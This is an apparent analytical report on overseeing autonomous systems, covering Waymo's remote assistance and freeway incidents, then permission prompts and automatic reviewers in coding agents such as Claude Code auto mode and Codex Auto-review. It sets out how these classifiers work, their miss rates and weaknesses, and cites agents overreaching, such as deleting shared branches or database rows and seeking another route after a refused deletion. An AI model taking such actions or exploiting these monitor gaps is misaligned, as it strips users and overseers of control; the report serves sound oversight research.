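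Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, concluded that governments need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The strongest reason is probably that slow answers mostly harm people outside the company, such as a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. Waymo pays the assistants' wages, and a company that considered only its own costs would hire too few assistants and let its cars wait too long. Mary Ellen Carroll, director of the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Waymo accepted at the hearing that its cars rely too much on emergency crews to move them.

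Waymo argued in its filing that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator to address, because the company had already identified improvements. It told the hearing that it had adjusted its driving software and trained its hotline staff better, but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed assistants, lost communications and blocked roads. A company could test such a plan by simulating a city-wide power cut and measuring the longest waits for an answer. This would be more informative than a promise that answers usually take seconds.

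Waymo cars were also involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and Mayor Lurie then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The gridlock doesn't show that the new software for dark signals failed, because a crowd is a different problem from a power cut.

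### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, citing two incidents. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV concluded the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety".

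Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in every market where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

After similar incidents in the spring, Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The new incidents happened after those corrections.

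Waymo filed two more recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed that software update on 6 November. AutoSpies, a car enthusiasts' site that summarises the filings, reports in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* that each recall covers 4,488 vehicles and that there were 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in them.

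There is no evidence so far that remote assistance contributed to the freeway incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's filing for the June recall, attributes the defect to the car's software, which may fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The DMV's published statement about November describes what the cars did and doesn't mention remote assistants. Neither document rules out that a car asked for help and got bad advice, as in the school bus case.

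If the cars didn't request help, these were missed referrals, which more assistants or shorter queues would not have prevented. A car that doesn't detect a closed lane won't request help with it, just as KnowNo doesn't request help when its language model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. In December the cars had requested help at intersections they could usually cross safely, so making them request help more readily or less readily across the board would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. To reduce both, Waymo would have to make the cars better at detecting situations they can't interpret correctly.

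Even a car that recognised its mistake might ask for help too late on a freeway. At 65 mph it travels about 870 metres in 30 seconds, which could take it well into a construction zone. McNamara acknowledges in the letter that Waymo did not design remote assistance to avoid collisions in real time, so the car would have to slow down or leave the lane before anyone answered.

The car in the recall over hand signals had more time. In May 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the intersection looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Because it was already stopped on the officer's signal, it could have waited for the officer to reappear or asked a remote assistant before it moved.

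## Permission prompts and automatic review in coding agents

Waymo shares its cars' questions among about 70 assistants, but a coding agent sends all its questions to the developer who started it. Coding agents are language models with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and using online services. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and waits for the developer's answer, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A developer may get hundreds of these prompts a day. In 2026 both companies introduced modes in which a second model answers most of them.

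### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026 and interprets it as a sign that many people click without reading. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because most of the commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic reviewer for Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of requests.

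Users' settings are better evidence of approval fatigue. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users had authorised the agent to do almost anything so that they could avoid its questions.

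*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. The way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some involved both. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. The reports don't show how often agents cause damage, since people rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong.

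Developers who review code carefully aren't necessarily careful with permission prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing the code later doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

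Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey is based on self-reports and can't establish causes. Still, the finding is discouraging because Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies partly on overseers' awareness of automation bias.

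The developers who gave their agents the most autonomy also tended to review actions least. Most respondents (83%) said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. The hardest task was understanding code they hadn't written, just as Bainbridge's operators had trouble understanding decisions they hadn't made.

### Approving plans instead of single actions

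Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual actions. These figures show that people who approve nearly every command are still willing to refuse a plan. They don't measure how vigilant users are, because nobody knows how many of the plans were bad, and a user who rejects a plan may only want something changed.

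A likely reason is that developers judge a plan against what they want, which they know better than the machine does. Judging a command requires technical knowledge and close reading, often in the middle of other work. Wu and colleagues found that developers mostly interrupted an agent because it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. A plan can reveal the first two problems before the agent starts work.

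However, a plan can't list everything an agent will come across. An agent with an approved plan to "remove unused files" still has to decide which files are unused, and a mistake may not be visible until the agent issues the command. In the same survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when their instructions were ambiguous. These preferences resemble Gillespie's triggers for critical actions more than a prompt for every command.

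A developer's answer to a prompt can also be ambiguous. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an approach. A developer who refuses a command that deletes a folder may object to that command or to deleting the folder at all. If the agent treats the refusal as applying only to the command, it may look for another way to delete the folder.

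They also warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may come from fatigue. A system that learned from a tired user's clicks would ask less often about the actions the user had stopped checking. The first version of Friday made serious mistakes after learning from a few sincere answers, and careless answers would be worse training data.

### The layers of auto mode

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a middle path between frequent prompts and no permission checks. Anthropic describes three tiers:

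1. **Allowed tools.** Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit almost any code.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can change files in the project folder without a check, because the developer can review and reverse the changes through version control, which keeps a history of the code.
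3. **Everything else.** A classifier, which is a separate language model, checks the remaining actions before they run. They include shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block an action if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

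The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, disabling security logs and bypassing review on shared systems. An action that matches a rule may still go ahead if the user has authorised it, but the classifier should not infer authorisation from the user's general goal. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in the code, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

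To make these decisions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might include a false claim that the user had already approved something, and the classifier might accept it. Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, since they may contain deliberately misleading text. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent if it looks suspicious.

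If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, a classifier that isn't given the agent's messages and tool results can't check whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it. But when Anthropic added the messages and results, the classifier did worse on a test of real overreaching actions. When Anthropic left out the user's messages along with the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

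Auto mode therefore uses a learned model for the final check, a step that Gillespie wanted to keep free of machine learning. Some fixed limits remain. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can have Claude Code ask, even in auto mode, before it runs commands that it recognises as reading files outside the working folders.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. Claude Code turns to the user only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no one to ask, it ends the process as a fail-safe.

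These limits rarely cause needless referrals. If the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in Anthropic's tests, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average. Three in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because an agent that retries a similar command is likely to be blocked by the same mistake.

Letting the agent continue also gives it more chances to do harm, so a low error rate for single actions doesn't guarantee a low rate over repeated attempts. If the agent makes three different attempts at something the user hasn't authorised, and the classifier misses each with a probability of 17%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. This figure assumes the attempts are independent, which they wouldn't fully be, and an agent that follows its instructions wouldn't make all three.

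An agent can also delegate part of its work to other agents, called subagents. A subagent treats the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so a task the user never wanted could appear authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and can block it. When the work comes back, the classifier also examines the subagent's full history of actions, because something the subagent read may have misled it, but at this stage it can only attach a warning to the results.

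The check at delegation is meant to stop an agent from passing on more authority than it has, a problem Gillespie left open. The check works only if the classifier detects that the user never asked for the task.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained harmless actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained 52 overreaching actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send data outside the organisation.

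| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents most of the false blocks but also approves some dangerous actions that the first stage would have stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks in 10,000 actions and lets through roughly one more dangerous action. At that rate, the second stage is worth having unless the dangerous action does more harm than about 780 false blocks. A false block usually leads only to a retry, so a leaked password could easily do more harm than 780 of them, but a deleted test file would not.

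The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which got through. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. The problem is similar to Friday's, except that Friday acted on silence, while the classifier infers too much from what the user said.

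Independent researchers got much worse results on harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. These led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project. The classifier checked the other 160, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones.

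Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's or estimate everyday performance. Their tests also predate Anthropic's changes to the classifier. But the results do show a weakness in the second tier, which treats edits to project files as safe because someone can undo them later.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. It remained optional for enterprise customers at first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while sessions that run without a user still started in manual mode.

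Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. They did coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

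Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were blocked only by the classifier and six only by the tester. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, and the testers would still have had to answer every prompt in their sessions. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

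Under the rule for deciding when to ask, someone who catches one error in 20 is hardly worth interrupting. The calculation assumes that testers would have behaved the same way if they had known about the classifier. They might have paid even less attention, or looked harder at the few remaining prompts.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue if the testers who saw the command late were otherwise similar to those who saw it early. But fatigue explains only part of the problem, because more than four out of five testers approved a clearly dangerous command even early in a session.

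These figures warrant caution because Anthropic sells the product and designed the study, although an outside vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. Developers with their own data at stake would probably catch more, though they may also be in more of a hurry. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and it was obvious. Real overreach is often less obvious, and the classifier missed more of it in March.

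The published results also don't include how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment. A program that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The 0.4% from March suggests that the classifier doesn't block everything, but that figure came from an earlier version and different actions.

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. This advice makes sense if the person reviews only a few important changes, knows the system and has time to think. The experiment, in which testers did much worse than the classifier, didn't test that kind of review.

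### Real sessions and simulated attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated each one for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

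These sessions involved real work, but the users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier tasks. The percentages above also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode is safer overall. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones, those percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones. These flag rates are invented, but without the real ones nobody can rule out that automatic sessions are harmful more often.

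Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, ran simulated attacks against the classifier. After Anthropic improved it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested whether hostile instructions in material an agent reads could make it harm the user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models even without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent. The test was more informative about Codex, where automatic review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

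Anthropic commissioned this comparison with its competitor OpenAI, which had released a new version of its reviewer the week before the results appeared. Willison (2026), a programmer who had predicted a major security disaster with coding agents in 2026, wrote that he would like to be wrong but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Codex can act inside the sandbox without asking, but it has to request permission to do anything outside it. In Auto-review mode, the request goes to a separate agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits don't change.

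Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three. In manual mode the user would have answered all 720 requests, so automatic review cut interruptions from 720 to three, a factor of 240. Trębacz and colleagues say the usual reduction is about 200-fold.

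The two products differ in what their reviewers check and know:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewer | Safe tools, actions the user's rules allow, edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox and its rules allow |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | These, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
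| When the agent must stop | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 rejections in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |

The Codex reviewer can therefore check where a job number came from, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. But it also reads the agent's explanations and any misleading text in files. Anthropic found that its own classifier did worse with this information, but nobody has published a test comparing the two approaches on the same model and actions.

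The Codex reviewer rejected 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach. Claude Code's classifier caught 83% in March, but those were real cases, so the two figures can't be compared directly. OpenAI also generated its own test cases, so its figure is no more independent than Anthropic's.

Codex users can select an action the reviewer rejected and approve it for one more attempt. The reviewer takes this approval into account but can still reject the action if its policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of rejection. In that case the human's answer is only advice, as it is with Waymo's cars, although a Codex user can switch to another mode.

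The sandbox is closer to Gillespie's authorised power than auto mode's learned classifier is, because a fixed limit determines what needs review. OpenAI advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. But the sandbox's protection depends on its settings, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside it. The reviewer also never examines actions inside the sandbox, where an agent could still delete a day's work.

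Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and won't reliably stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. They think stopping such a model requires other methods, such as monitoring its written reasoning.

### Showing the consequences of an action

People might review actions better if prompts included more information. In an example from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a report and later asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that describes only the last step gives the user no reason to refuse. Machines can likewise overload a power supply while each stays within its own limit.

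In one study, 80 volunteers were each asked to make 12 decisions with one of four kinds of prompt. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
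| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The best prompt more than halved unsafe approvals, but decisions took about twice as long and reported workload rose from 27.3 to 43.0 on a 100-point scale. At these median times, 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Half of the actions were unsafe, which gave the volunteers reason to stay alert. A developer who sees one unsafe action in 1,000 would probably do worse.

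The volunteers saw correct statements of the consequences, but a real system would have to work these out itself. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces which files an agent used to make another file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and the rest would not have appeared in a prompt.

A machine reviewer can benefit from the same kind of information. The same cleanup command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't mention. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files the command changed, whether it read any passwords and whether it tried to use the network. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request to decide whether to approve the command. If the model rejects it, Caper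 restores the earlier state.

In a test that hid harmful behaviour inside ordinary-looking tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. One of the six was auto mode, but it ran with a classifier model from OpenAI, so the result doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's product. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so it disables the network during the trial run, which makes it less useful for agents that need to send emails or make payments.

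### Agents that do more than write code

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. It noted that its published safety data applied specifically to Claude Code. Unlike changes to a program, which a developer can usually reverse, a message cannot be taken back once the recipient has read it.

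Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested permissions for everyday tasks with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to decide whether to approve each action. For another, a model allowed eight actions automatically and asked about the other ten. The third group first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

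| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model decided what to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group that set its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Most of them preferred to decide case by case, although Yan had hoped that rules would settle decisions in advance, as van Diggelen and colleagues recommend. Some later participants were not randomly assigned to a group. The session also took only about 11 minutes, so the experiment can't show how people would adjust their rules over weeks.

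The result for the second group also shows a risk of returning decisions to a human. The model asked about all seven unrequested actions, but people approved 46% of them. Auto mode avoids this risk at first by blocking an action and letting the agent look for another way. Once it reaches its limit of blocked actions, it depends on the same kind of human answer.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would probably welcome. Fewer let it buy a $25 lounge pass or post publicly that they were away. A reviewer that looks mainly for destructive or irreversible actions might approve the lounge pass purchase, and whether that is an error depends on the person paying for it.
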